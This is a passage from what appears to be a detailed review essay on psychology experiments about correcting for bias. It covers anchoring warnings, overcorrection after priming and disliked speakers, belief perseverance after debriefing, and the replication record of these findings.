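Wilson and colleagues had predicted that the warnings would not be enough. In the correct warnings, they told people about the bias and its direction and asked them to avoid it, but did not tell them its size. A student who knew that the anchor had raised her estimate still had to decide whether to subtract 50 physicians or 500.

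Most participants also thought the anchor had little or no effect on them, so many may have corrected only slightly because they believed that was enough. This fits the flexible correction model, in which people remove the bias they think they have. It also helps explain why people make opposite errors with anchors and primes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people readily believe a word they have just read can affect their impression of a stranger, so they correct for it, often too much. They find it much harder to believe that an arbitrary number could affect their guess about physicians.

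No group in Study 5 learned how large the effect was, so the experiment can't show whether that information would have been enough for students to correct their estimates. It would also have been hard to apply. If all the students had subtracted the average bias of 526, anyone who had guessed 400 would have ended up with a negative number of physicians. Telling them that the anchor more than triples the average estimate might have worked better, but that ratio would still have been wrong for students whom the anchor had affected more or less than average.

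Wilson and colleagues also suggest that people may have changed their answers because they felt they were supposed to, but they doubt this because the answers were anonymous. Even with anonymity, though, people could have treated the instructions as a clue. A student who has no idea how many physicians there are, and who reads that large numbers make people guess too high, may conclude that the true number is low. She would then lower her estimate without any sense of how the anchor had affected her. The experiment can't distinguish this from a real attempt to correct, and the false warning doesn't help, since people could have taken that as a clue too.

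### Anchors that people supply themselves

People can also come up with their own anchor. Someone who doesn't know when George Washington became president may remember that the Declaration of Independence dates from 1776, realise that he must have taken office later, and work forward from there. Psychologists call 1776 a self-generated anchor, as opposed to one provided by an experimenter.

Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, argued that warnings help with self-generated anchors but not with provided ones, because the two work differently. They applied the older theory of anchoring and adjustment to self-generated anchors. In this theory, people start at the anchor and move away from it in steps until they reach a value that seems reasonable. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) examines why they stop too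 soon. The usual explanation is that many values seem plausible, and people settle for one of the first they reach, on the side nearest the anchor. A warning could persuade them to keep adjusting.

Strack and Mussweiler's selective accessibility model, proposed in 1997, offers an explanation for the effect of anchors that an experimenter provides. When asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles, people consider whether it might be about 1,200 miles long. That brings to mind things they know that fit such a length, and they base their estimate on this one-sided selection. In this model, people aren't adjusting step by step away from the anchor, so a warning can't make them adjust further.

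Epley and Gilovich tested the effect of a warning on 48 people at a train station near Boston. Each person answered six questions for which people tend to generate their own anchor and six that provided one. One of the first kind asked for the freezing point of vodka, which people tend to estimate by starting from the freezing point of water. One of the second kind asked whether the telephone was invented before or after 1920, and then in what year. People who were warned moved further from their self-generated anchors than those who were not, but the warning made no difference to the effect of the provided anchors.

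This experiment had only about 24 people in each group, enough to detect a large effect but not to estimate its size well. Smith and Norris, in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated it with 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents, together about twelve times as many people as in the original. For self-generated anchors, the warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, made no difference in another and reduced it in the third, with no reliable effect overall. It also had no reliable effect for provided anchors, and those results were consistent across the three samples.

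The samples differed more than chance would usually produce, so the warning may have worked differently in different settings. But nobody had predicted this pattern, and a warning that helps some people and makes others worse is not much use unless one can tell beforehand whom it will help.

Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, ran three more replications with 657 people in total. They tested whether anchoring changed when people were warned about it, when they enjoyed hard thinking more or less, or when they had to keep something else in mind at the same time. They found strong anchoring but no evidence that any of these factors changed it, for either kind of anchor. Only some of the 657 people took part in the test of warnings.

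In 2021, Kroworsch and colleagues reported a replication of one of Epley and Gilovich's 2006 studies. According to the page on *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* in an online atlas of replications kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, they concluded that they had evidence *against* the idea that warnings change how people adjust from self-generated anchors. That is a stronger conclusion than a failure to find an effect.

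The wording of the warning may matter. Smith and Norris used one that describes an estate agent who starts from the price of the last house she valued and so may value the next one too high or too low. They then asked people not to anchor too much on the first information that comes to mind and to adjust their estimates, but didn't say in which direction. People who generated their own anchor usually know which way to adjust, but people who were given one often don't. If Simmons and colleagues are right about direction, Epley and Gilovich's original result could have arisen even if the two kinds of anchor worked in the same way.

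Study 5 used provided anchors, but most of its warnings stated the direction of the bias, and people in the last group had a second chance to answer. Its partial corrections are therefore compatible with the failed replications. Warning people that a first number may mislead them seems to help little, while telling them that it has made their answer too high and inviting them to change it seems to help somewhat more.

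### The meta-analysis and the metastudy

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, combines 2,601 effect sizes from earlier studies, 1,280 of them from comparisons of a high anchor with a low one. The average effect is large, with a Hedges' *g* of 0.825. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' average estimates, divided by the typical spread of estimates within a group. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.825 means that a typical person who saw the high anchor would give a higher estimate than about four in five people who saw the low one.

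The effect remained large after Schley and Weingarten adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than negative ones. But the results varied a great deal, and almost 94% of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to how strongly any particular anchor will affect people.

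Anchoring was weaker in studies that offered incentives and in studies that tried to reduce the bias. Such comparisons can mislead, because studies that offer incentives may also differ from those that don't in their questions, anchors or participants. An experiment that randomly assigns people to conditions avoids this problem.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports an experiment of this sort with 1,968 people and many variations in the procedure. It was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their plans in advance. Debiasing again reduced anchoring, while incentives had little or no effect. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier paper that presented both the meta-analysis and the metastudy, also notes that their results for incentives differ. The benefit of incentives in the older literature may therefore have come from other differences between the studies,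 but the benefit of debiasing can't be dismissed in that way.

Neither finding shows that a warning is enough. Debiasing can mean giving people a warning, but it can also mean asking them to think of reasons why the anchor might be wrong, a method known as considering the opposite. The meta-analysis cites an experiment on this second method. If the second method worked well and warnings did nothing, an average over the two would still show a benefit from debiasing.

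Schley and Weingarten also cite an experiment by Thorsteinson (2021) on precise offers in negotiation. Counteroffers tend to be closer to a precise opening offer, such as €14,875, than to a round one. Thorsteinson found that knowing about this tactic did not reduce its effect on people's counteroffers. This experiment comes closer to testing the effect of knowledge alone, though it concerns the precision of an anchor rather than anchoring in general.

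The metastudy found that anchoring was stronger when people had to keep something else in mind, whereas Röseler and colleagues had found no such effect with about a third as many people. If their failed replications were too small to detect the effect of a second task, they may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from warnings. A large benefit is much harder to reconcile with their results and those of Smith and Norris.

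### Incidental anchors

In all the experiments on warnings described so far, people had a reason to think about the anchor, because they compared it with the answer or had started from it themselves. Some psychologists have argued that a number, such as one in a product's name, can bias an estimate merely by being nearby. Critcher and Gilovich reported such effects in 2008 and called these numbers incidental environmental anchors.

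FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors* lists two attempts to replicate the effect, both of which failed. One was part of Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known psychology experiments. The original study had found an effect of 0.30 standard deviations on people's estimates of sales, and the replication found 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the other, Shanks and colleagues (2020) found no significant effect of incidental anchors but strong effects of ordinary ones. They concluded that anchoring occurs only when people have to think explicitly about the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* that experiments on subliminal anchors, which are numbers flashed too briefly for people to notice, have also failed to replicate.

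These failures cast some doubt on other parts of Wilson and colleagues' 1996 article. In Study 2, for example, some students only had to check whether their identification number was in red or blue ink, and even they gave somewhat higher estimates than students who had no number. In Study 3, students copied out numbers for what they thought was a handwriting study, then estimated how many of their fellow students would get cancer. Those who copied five pages gave higher estimates than those who copied one page or none. The effects were small to moderate and now need repeating. But copying out 35 numbers takes more attention than glancing at a product's name, so the failed replications don't test quite the same thing.

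The anchoring effect in Study 5 is more credible, because all eight anchor groups compared the number with the quantity they were about to estimate. Shanks and colleagues found strong anchoring with this standard procedure. The meta-analysis suggests that anchors have weaker effects when people know they are random, and the students in Study 5 thought theirs was random, but it still had a large effect. Later research therefore gives little reason to doubt that the anchor biased the students' estimates, but it is much less certain that the warnings removed nearly half of that bias.

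### What the theories of anchoring imply for warnings

If anchoring occurs because people adjust too little, a warning should help by making them less satisfied with their first plausible answer. It should help most when they know which direction to adjust, but they still won't know how far. A student who has adjusted her estimate from 1,930 physicians down to 700 may go on to 500 after a warning, and if 500 also seems plausible, she has no reason to continue. The theory therefore predicts that a warning will reduce anchoring, but not necessarily eliminate it.

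The selective accessibility model gives less reason to expect warnings to work. Suppose that the comparison with 1,930 makes a student think of the university hospital and all its specialists. A warning won't make her forget them, and if she starts again, she will probably draw on the same one-sided evidence. She can still lower her answer, but she has to guess by how much. An early warning would help if it led her to think of different things during the comparison, such as how small the town is, but telling her only that large numbers push estimates up gives her no particular reason to do that.

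The results of Study 5 fit either theory. People who were warned lowered their estimates part of the way, as the adjustment theory would suggest. Early warnings worked no better than later ones, as one would expect if a warning doesn't change what comes to mind. But with about 45 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for early warnings.

Simmons and colleagues argue that the selective accessibility and adjustment theories are compatible. Comparison with an anchor may make values near it seem more plausible, while people also deliberately adjust away from it, and sometimes back towards it. Provided and self-generated anchors would then not need separate explanations. The researchers' main evidence is that motivation increased adjustment from both kinds of anchor when people were sure which direction to adjust, which selective accessibility alone does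 not predict.

Later findings have cast doubt on both theories. *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (Harris, Blower and colleagues, 2019) reports several unsuccessful attempts to reproduce one of the findings on which that model is based. Röseler and colleagues (2025) cite this work and consider the model falsified. The metastudy's results also fit the model less well than they fit the adjustment theory.

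However, the same 2025 paper reports four preregistered studies with 898 people in total that count against the adjustment theory. If people move away from an anchor step by step, those with less time should take fewer steps and stay closer to it. In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure that was about double or half the true length. The experimenters told them whether the river was longer or shorter than that figure, so they knew which way to adjust. Some had about two minutes for thirty rivers, and others had as long as they liked. Estimates were on average 1,567 kilometres longer after high anchors than after low ones, but the anchors did not have a significantly stronger effect on people with less time.

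The other three studies also found no effect of time, but two of them are less informative because they used unusual ways of answering and did not reliably produce anchoring. Another weakness is that people with the time limit in the river study answered faster but did not report feeling more hurried. Röseler and colleagues accept that adjustment might happen on a timescale they did not test. They would discard the current version of the theory, but they still expect some kind of adjustment model to do best in the end. In an earlier experiment by Frech and colleagues (2020), people who wrote down each step of a price negotiation did move steadily away from the anchor, in smaller and smaller steps.

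The metastudy's results also support another possibility, that anchors have more influence on noisier judgments, those that would vary more if people made them again. Greater knowledge was associated with weaker anchoring in the metastudy, as in Wilson and colleagues' first study. A warning about anchoring does not teach people anything about physicians or rivers, so on this account there is little reason to expect it to make their estimates much steadier.

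Researchers still dispute what causes anchoring. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used people's eye movements while they made estimates to reach the conclusion in their title, *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*. *A Guide to the Literature on Anchoring* likewise attributes the effect to several processes that all draw estimates towards the anchor. If more than one process is involved, a warning might get people to move further from the anchor without changing the evidence they have in mind, and their estimates would improve but remain biased.

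## Experiments in which people correct too far or in the wrong direction

People warned about an anchor usually correct too little for its influence. In experiments with influences they find easier to believe in, such as a word they have just read, a rude remark or the thought of a tropical beach, people have corrected too much or corrected for an effect that did not exist.

### A reminder that reversed the effect of a prime

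Strack and colleagues tested whether remembering a prime changes its effect on a judgment. Earlier studies had found that people who remembered the priming words were more likely to show a contrast effect. But people who think harder about someone might both form a contrasting impression and remember more of the words, so those studies could not show that remembering caused the contrast. Strack and colleagues therefore randomly chose who would be reminded of the words.

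They recruited 83 students for a "study on perception and cognition" and gave each of them a small tape recorder that played all the instructions. The session had five steps:

1. The students heard ten tones, marked each one as high or low, and wrote down the word that came before it. For some students, four of these words meant something like "friendly" or "helpful". For the others, the four words meant something like "dishonourable".
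2. As a distraction, they searched a list of 104 numbers for those divisible by 7.
3. Half of them then spent 40 seconds answering questions about the tones, such as how many of the words had been adjectives. This was the reminder.
4. Everyone heard a story about Thomas, a research assistant with access to the faculty's desks. His friend has already failed an exam once and is afraid of failing again, so Thomas gives him some of the questions.
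5. They rated how much they liked Thomas, described him in a sentence or less, and rated him on a scale from dishonest to friendly and helpful.

Thomas acted both helpfully and dishonestly, so the words could influence how students saw him. The reminder did not mention bias or ask anyone to correct for it. In the results below, higher scores are more favourable to Thomas.

| Measure | Reminder? | After positive words | After negative words |
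|---|---|---|---|
| Liking (1 to 9) | No | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| Liking (1 to 9) | Yes | 5.60 | 6.95 |
| Dishonest to helpful (1 to 9) | No | 6.15 | 4.60 |
| Dishonest to helpful (1 to 9) | Yes | 5.65 | 6.91 |
| Tone of the description (1 to 5) | No | 2.87 | 1.85 |
| Tone of the description (1 to 5) | Yes | 2.55 | 2.57 |

Without the reminder, students liked Thomas more after positive words than after negative ones, but with the reminder they liked him more after negative words. If the reminded students had removed exactly the influence of the words, they would have liked him equally after either kind.

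Strack and colleagues suggest that the reminded students realised the words might be affecting their view of Thomas, assumed that nasty words would make him seem nastier, and overcorrected. In the notation used earlier, the words had produced a gap *b* of 1.15 points in liking, and the correction *c* was 2.50 points. This left a gap of 1.35 points in the opposite direction, slightly larger than the original. These figures are rough, because each group had only about twenty students and the calculation assumes that the reminder did nothing except prompt a correction.

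Most of the change came from students who had written down negative words. The reminder raised their liking for Thomas by 2.00 points, but lowered liking by only 0.50 points among students who had written down positive words. Strack and colleagues mention that this may be because people assume most others are fairly nice, so a favourable impression seems normal, while an unfavourable one looks more like the result of a bias.

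Strack and colleagues say in their discussion that they did not predict the reversal, although they present it in their results section as part of the hypothesis. If they did not predict it, it needs more support than one small experiment can give, because theories of correction can fit almost any result after the fact.

The students also described Thomas in a sentence of their own, and two judges who didn't know which group each student was in rated how favourable the descriptions were. Among reminded students, the descriptions were almost equally favourable after positive and negative words. They should have been kinder after positive words if those students had only adjusted their ratings, and kinder after negative words if they had formed a new impression biased in the opposite direction. The result looks more like a successful correction. The students may have overcorrected only when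 rating Thomas on a scale, or a single sentence may have been too crude a measure to pick up the reversal.

### Corrections that follow people's theories

Strack and colleagues did not ask the students how they thought the words had affected them. Wegener and Petty measured beliefs of this kind and then tested whether people's corrections followed them.

In one of their tasks, people think about the weather in tropical holiday destinations and then rate the weather in the American Midwest. Vaughn and Weary (2003), in *Causal Uncertainty and Correction of Judgments*, used a similar task and checked people's theories about it. They asked 29 students how being in their dream holiday destination would affect their view of an ordinary place, from −4 (less pleasant) to +4 (more pleasant). The average answer was −2.34, so most of them expected a contrast effect.

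In the first of four experiments, Petty and Wegener found that people expected some combinations of context and target to produce contrast and others to produce assimilation. The second experiment produced both the expected contrast and the corrections towards the context described earlier, although nobody had told participants the direction of the bias.

The third experiment tested whether an instruction to correct changes people's judgments or only how they use the rating scale. After thinking about Hawaii, someone might use the word "desirable" more sparingly, and so rate Des Moines lower without thinking any less of its weather. Petty and Wegener found that such changes in language did not explain the corrections. In the fourth experiment, subtler cues produced the same corrections as an explicit instruction, which makes it less likely that people were just doing as they were told.

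Wegener and Petty followed this up in 1995 and found that people's theories often predicted the size of their corrections as well as the direction, according to the summary by Petty and colleagues. Petty and colleagues also describe unpublished data from 1996 that compare people within a single context. Everyone heard the same persuasive message through static and got the same instruction to correct. Earlier in the session, in what looked like a separate study, participants had said how they thought such noise would affect listeners. Those who thought it would put listeners off gave the speaker and the message better ratings.

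The noise itself can't explain this difference, since everyone heard it. But the researchers could not assign theories to people at random. Someone who makes allowances for others, for example, might both expect noise to be unfair to a speaker and rate speakers highly with or without noise.

### Correcting for a speaker people like or dislike

Petty and colleagues (1998) applied the same idea to persuasion. Students at Ohio State University read an interview with a college official who used to work at the University of Michigan, a rival. In one version he praised Ohio State's students, and in the other he called them less mature than Michigan's. The participants then read his speech in favour of making students pass general exams to graduate.

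The first experiment had 120 students. Just before giving their opinion of the exams, half read an instruction not to let anything besides the speech, such as their view of the speaker, influence them. Opinions are on a scale where zero is roughly the average.

| | Liked speaker | Disliked speaker |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| Instruction to correct | −0.07 | 0.23 |

The instruction slightly reversed the liked speaker's advantage. As in the experiment with Thomas, people corrected mostly for the negative influence. The instruction made students significantly more favourable to the disliked speaker's proposal, while the change for the liked speaker was small enough to be chance. Every group knew something about the speaker, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the original gap came from liking one speaker and how much from disliking the other.

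The instruction doesn't seem to have worked by making students think harder about the exams. Some had read strong arguments, such as a rise of over $4,000 in graduates' starting salaries, and others weak ones, such as the claim that exams motivate students by making them anxious. Students who scrutinise a speech more closely should be more affected by the quality of its arguments, but the instruction didn't change how much argument quality affected them.

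The second experiment tested what happens when people have no bias to correct. Petty and colleagues gave 56 students the strong arguments. To give half of them good reason to think about the speech, they told them that the exams might begin the following year and gave them a single digit to remember. They told the other half that the exams might begin in ten years and gave them a seven-digit number to remember. The opinion scale ran from −16 to +16.

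Without an instruction to correct, distracted students rated the proposal 12.14 on average if they liked the speaker and 6.00 if they disliked him. Students who could concentrate rated it 9.00 and 8.43, so the speaker had hardly affected them. Yet both groups corrected when asked to. Across the two groups, the instruction raised the average rating of the disliked speaker's proposal from 7.21 to 11.64 and lowered that of the liked speaker's from 10.57 to 9.29.

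These changes add up to a correction of 5.71 points. That was about right for the distracted students, whose opinions the speaker had shifted by 6.14 points. For those who had concentrated, the bias was 0.57 points, so a 5.71-point correction would have been ten times too large. These students ended up favouring the proposal more when it came from the man who had insulted them.

This is good evidence that people correct for the bias they expect, whether or not they have it. But the experiment had only seven students in each of its eight conditions. The analysis found no reliable difference between the corrections of the two halves, and with groups this small it could easily have missed one.

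Petty and colleagues also left out some of the data. They had planned to test more students, but about midway through, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State. They analysed the later sessions separately because the defeat seemed likely to affect how students reacted to a speaker from Michigan. The reason is sensible and they reported it openly, but it means they chose which sessions to analyse after the study had begun.

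The students Petty and colleagues left out said they had made less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, and the instruction to correct had no effect on their opinions. The researchers suggest that these students may have thought their dislike was justified. If so, they no longer saw its influence as unwanted and had no reason to correct for it.

### Blanket and conditional warnings

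An instruction to correct implies that there is something to correct. In three studies with 333 students in total, *The smell of bias* (Stapel, Martin and Schwarz, 1998) compared such an instruction with a warning that leaves people to decide for themselves whether there is anything to correct.

Khan and colleagues describe one of these studies, in which students rated holiday destinations either for their weather or for how satisfying it would be to work there, and then rated the weather in Midwestern cities. The earlier weather ratings were an obvious source of bias, and the job satisfaction ratings were a subtle one. Some students got a blanket warning that the earlier ratings would influence them. Others got a conditional warning, which asked them to adjust their ratings if they felt something might be having an unwanted influence.

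Students who got the blanket warning corrected their ratings whether or not the source of bias was obvious, while those who got the conditional warning corrected only when it was. A conditional warning may therefore prevent some needless corrections, but it does little about the influences that people are least likely to notice on their own. A blanket warning prompts people to correct for those influences too, but it risks making them correct when nothing has biased them.

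Vaughn and Weary later used the same conditional warning with 195 students who had thought about the weather in the Bahamas, Hawaii and Jamaica. The resulting bias was the obvious kind, so the warning should have worked. It worked mainly for students who often doubted that they understood the causes of things, and these students did not overcorrect. The results imply that a student with an average amount of doubt corrected only a little. This study, by a different research group, therefore only partly supported the original finding.

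Another reason for caution is that the first author, Diederik Stapel, committed fraud in 55 publications while at the universities of Groningen and Tilburg, according to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012). *The smell of bias* is older than those publications. The committee that investigated his earlier work in Amsterdam examined it and did not list it among the articles with evidence of fraud, and Khan and colleagues noted in 2014 that it had not been retracted. But the committee did find evidence of fraud in a 1999 article by Stapel on the timing of corrections, a finding he disputed. An article can pass this kind of check even if its data are unsound, so the difference between the two warnings needs a new test.

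### A withdrawn letter and an ambiguous remark

People can also overcorrect for information they know about and have good reason to reject. *Overcorrection* (2004), an article in a law journal, describes a study in which people evaluated two candidates for a job. One had two positive letters of recommendation. The other also had two, plus a negative letter that later turned out to be irrelevant. People should have rated the candidates equally once they set the negative letter aside, but they preferred the candidate who had received it.

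The participants could see the letter and knew that it counted against the candidate, so they didn't need to detect a hidden influence. They lacked only a sense of how far it had lowered their opinion, and they could even have gone back to the two good letters and judged the candidate again. The same article argues that this is a general pattern when people add information and then take it away, and that it could distort trials in which one side presents evidence and the other later refutes it.

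The result could have other causes, though. Praise might seem warmer after criticism, or people might feel sorry for a candidate whom an irrelevant letter had nearly harmed. Either would make the second candidate look better even if no one had misjudged the letter's influence.

Khan and colleagues studied a bias that people already had. They asked 130 women to read a conversation in which Ann tells Jim that she is getting Bs and Cs, and Jim asks whether she has thought about getting a tutor. His question could sound helpful or condescending. Women with more traditional views about gender rated Jim more favourably. But among women who had been told to adjust for anything that might bias them, with no mention of gender, those with more traditional views rated him *less* favourably.

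When Jim instead suggested that Ann switch to an easier subject, the women rated him badly whatever their views, and the instruction made no difference. They seem to have corrected their judgments only when they were unsure how to interpret his behaviour.

The reversal was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). It came mainly from women with traditional views, who became harsher on Jim, while the change among women with egalitarian views was too small to distinguish from chance. Khan and colleagues suggest that people may not think of egalitarian views as a bias. The women received the instruction before they read the conversation, so it may have changed how they understood Jim's remark instead of making them correct a judgment they had already made.

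### The replication record of priming

The Thomas experiment depends on priming in a way the others don't, because the four words must have had an effect before students could overcorrect for it. No one seems to have published a direct replication of the reminder. The closest large test of the priming step is the *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* by McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018).

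In Srull and Wyer's original experiment, people rearranged words into sentences, and some were given mostly sentences that described hostile acts. Everyone then read about a man named Donald who did things like insisting that a waitress replace dirty silverware. Those who had made mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. The experiment had 96 participants but only four in each condition, and the published figures may contain an error.

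Twenty-six laboratories repeated a simplified version with 7,373 people, of whom 5,610 were in the main analysis. The laboratories renamed the man Ronald so that nobody would think of Donald Trump. The hostile sentences made him seem 0.08 points more hostile, which is too little to matter in practice. Participants also rated ambiguous acts after the story, and the hostile sentences made these seem 0.08 points less hostile.

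This makes it hard to assume that four words could shift opinions of Thomas by more than a point, though it does not directly refute Strack and colleagues' result, because they used different words and a different task. If the words couldn't have that effect, the difference among students without a reminder was probably a fluke. Reminded students might still have corrected for an influence they only imagined, as students did with the speaker, but that would be needless correction rather than overcorrection.

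Other priming findings have also failed to replicate when independent teams tested them. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of experiments on how primes affect people's thoughts, attitudes and behaviour. Of the 18 replications whose team included an author of the original study, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 independent replications did, and their average effect was practically zero (*d* = 0.002, on much the same scale as Hedges' *g*).

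Some researchers still defend priming. Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 862 effects on behavior and concluded that priming is real, with an average *d* of 0.37. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a critique of that analysis, points out that the average among preregistered studies was only about 0.02. That figure is uncertain because only three of the 224 reports were preregistered. But the larger average comes mostly from older studies, in which researchers could choose what to report after seeing the results, and combining many such studies does not remove the bias this can cause.

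Stroebe and Strack raise a different objection to the failed replications. They argue that the same procedure can mean different things to different people at different times, so an exact copy of an experiment may not test the same idea. This is possible, and the researchers who renamed Donald evidently agreed. But it would be surprising if all 52 independent attempts lacked the right conditions. Anyone who thinks they did should be able to name those conditions and produce the effect under them.

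The distinction between assimilation and contrast can also make a failed replication look like a discovery. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) gives an example from research on whether words about old age make people walk more slowly. A 1998 article found only a small, statistically nonsignificant effect and treated the missing effect as a condition for a new contrast effect. If researchers can explain a shift in either direction, they can find support for their theory in chance results. This flexibility also makes results like the reversal in the Thomas experiment easy to publish, though that reversal may be real.

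The other experiments are less exposed to these failures. The speakers' insults and praise were obvious to everyone who read them, as was the letter about the job candidate, and Khan and colleagues used no primes. The holiday task falls in between. Vaughn and Weary call the tropical destinations "primes", but people knowingly think about one set of places and then rate another, an ordinary comparison that needs no subtle influence. The main weakness of these experiments is that they are small and few people have repeated them.

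### Contrast that does not come from correction

Even if the reminder did reverse the effect of the words, the students may not have been correcting for bias. Being asked to recall words like "dishonourable" might have given them a standard to compare Thomas with, and he may have seemed decent next to a dishonourable person. This would produce the same ratings even if no one suspected a bias, and it would explain why the reminder changed the ratings without mentioning one.

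DeCoster and Claypool's (2004) *A Meta-Analysis of Priming Effects on Impression Formation* treated contrast from comparison and contrast from deliberate correction as separate effects and found evidence of both. But the analysis predates the large replications, and it found an assimilation effect of 0.35 standard deviations, much larger than anything the 26 laboratories could detect. Its other averages may also be inflated.

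Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some of the reminded students a second task to do while they rate Thomas, which Strack and colleagues did not do. Correcting takes effort, so the distraction should reduce the contrast if correction causes it, but not if the contrast comes from a quick comparison with a dishonourable person.

The speaker experiments avoid this problem because the instruction to correct came after students had read the speech and gave them nothing new to compare the speaker with. But as with the warnings about anchors, students may have taken the instruction as a hint, here that the researchers thought the disliked speaker's proposal deserved a better rating. To rule this out, an experimenter could tell students that the researchers have no view on the exams, and later ask in an apparently unrelated survey whether they would vote for the exams. If the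 instruction had only made students want to please the researchers, it should not affect their survey answers.

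## Experiments on information people are told to disregard

Sometimes people learn that the information behind one of their beliefs was false, or that a rule forbids them to use it. Unlike Ms. Green, they are told what might have biased them, and they may even know that the information deserves no weight. Experiments with false test scores, courtroom evidence and corrected news reports have tested whether this knowledge is enough to undo the information's influence.

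### False scores on a test

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) reported two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Students tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fakes, a task that supposedly measured their social sensitivity. The experimenters then gave them scores unrelated to their answers, so that some believed they had done well and others that they had done badly.

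The experimenters then debriefed the students, explaining that the scores were fixed in advance and handed out at random. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) report in *Perseverance of Social Theories* that the students understood and accepted this. But those with high false scores still rated their ability more highly than those with low ones, and expected to do better at the task in future. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

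The students knew that a random score deserved no weight, but they could not tell how much it had already changed their opinion of themselves.

The experimenters gave some students a longer "process" debriefing that also described belief perseverance. Greenspan and Loftus (2021) report in *What happens after debriefing?* that this removed more of the false scores' effect than disclosure alone. One likely reason is that it cast doubt on the students' later thoughts as well as on the score. Suppose a student with a high score tries to explain it and remembers sensing that a friend was unhappy before anyone else did. When she learns the score was invented, the memory is still true and still seems to show that she is perceptive. Only the longer debriefing gives her a reason to ask why she thought of that memory and not of the times she misread people.

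As with the warnings about anchors, students may also have taken the longer debriefing as a hint, in this case about which answer would look foolish.

Pride can't fully explain perseverance, because students who only watched someone else get the false score and the debriefing also kept their first impression of her. It may still contribute. *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (Miketta, 2018) describes a later study in which observers and recipients held on to retracted praise equally, but recipients gave up retracted criticism more readily than observers did.

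Another possibility is that the false score acts as an anchor. The ordinary debriefing leaves students wondering how they really did, with only the false score to start from. However, people who counted backwards from 200 in threes between getting a score and hearing that it was false showed less perseverance. Miketta notes that some researchers take this as evidence against anchoring, because distracted people should rely on anchors more. The result fits better with the idea that people need time to think of reasons for their score.

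Debriefing may be even less effective at repairing feelings. In five experiments, Miketta threatened people's self-esteem, for example with false negative feedback, and then debriefed them. The debriefings did not undo the harm, and some effects lasted a day or longer. In two more experiments, people played a virtual ball game in which the other players left them out. A debriefing that researchers had thought especially effective did not noticeably improve their mood.

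These results don't show that people still believed the feedback, because someone can know that an insult was scripted and still feel upset, and people may also resent the deception. Either way, they lacked what Wilson and Brekke called control. Miketta also describes an experiment by Sherman and Kim in which people learned false meanings, pleasant or unpleasant, for Chinese characters. They then learned the true, neutral meanings and could remember them, but still preferred the characters first given a pleasant meaning.

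### Explanations that outlast the evidence

Anderson and colleagues tested whether explaining a false finding makes people hold on to it. They gave Stanford students case studies of two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful, with each man's answers to a test of how willing he was to take risks. The successful man was the risk-taker for half of the students and the cautious one for the other half.

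Both patterns are easy to explain, because a good firefighter has to be brave enough to enter a burning building and careful enough not to get people killed. In the first experiment, everyone wrote an explanation of the pattern they had seen, and most then learned that it was fictitious. Those who had read about a successful risk-taker were still more inclined to think that risk-takers make better firefighters than those who had read the opposite.

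The second experiment, with 60 students, varied whether the students wrote an explanation. Afterwards, they estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option on the test, did the same for five new questions, and predicted whether four new trainees would succeed. The table shows the difference between the two halves of the sample, where zero would mean the false cases had no influence.

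| Measure | Not debriefed | Debriefed after explaining | Debriefed without explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices on the test (percentage points) | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| Risky choices on new questions (percentage points) | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Predictions for new trainees (out of 8) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

The debriefing removed at least half of the gap among students who had not written an explanation, but no more than a third among those who had. Anderson and colleagues argue that an explanation becomes independent of the evidence that prompted it. They give the example of a scientist who has worked out why early humans might have lived in a region, and still thinks they probably did after the fossils turn out to be worthless.

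Each group had only ten students, and on the first measure the difference between explaining and not explaining could be due to chance. The experiment also had no group that wrote an explanation without being debriefed. Explaining may have strengthened students' belief before the debriefing, in which case the debriefing might have removed as much of the belief as usual and still left more of it.

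Keeping a belief after losing the evidence that prompted it can be rational. A false case study might make someone think of a reason why caution matters in a fire that is good regardless of the case. Anderson and colleagues accept this, but they point out that they could lead students to opposite beliefs just by giving them different cases, and those beliefs can't both be right. The students did not notice how easily they could have come to believe the opposite. One who had seen the risk-taker succeed warned the experimenters that it would be "impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

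The students may have considered only one side because no one asked them during the debriefing to explain the opposite pattern. They learned that their two firefighters were invented, but not that they could have written an equally convincing page about two firefighters who fit that pattern.

### Facts that people can't trace to a source

People have to recognise a piece of information before they can disregard it. Marks and Arkes tested how much this matters in eight experiments. In the first, people read an essay about the American Revolutionary War. When later asked to disregard what they had learned from it, they failed, regardless of how long they had spent reading.

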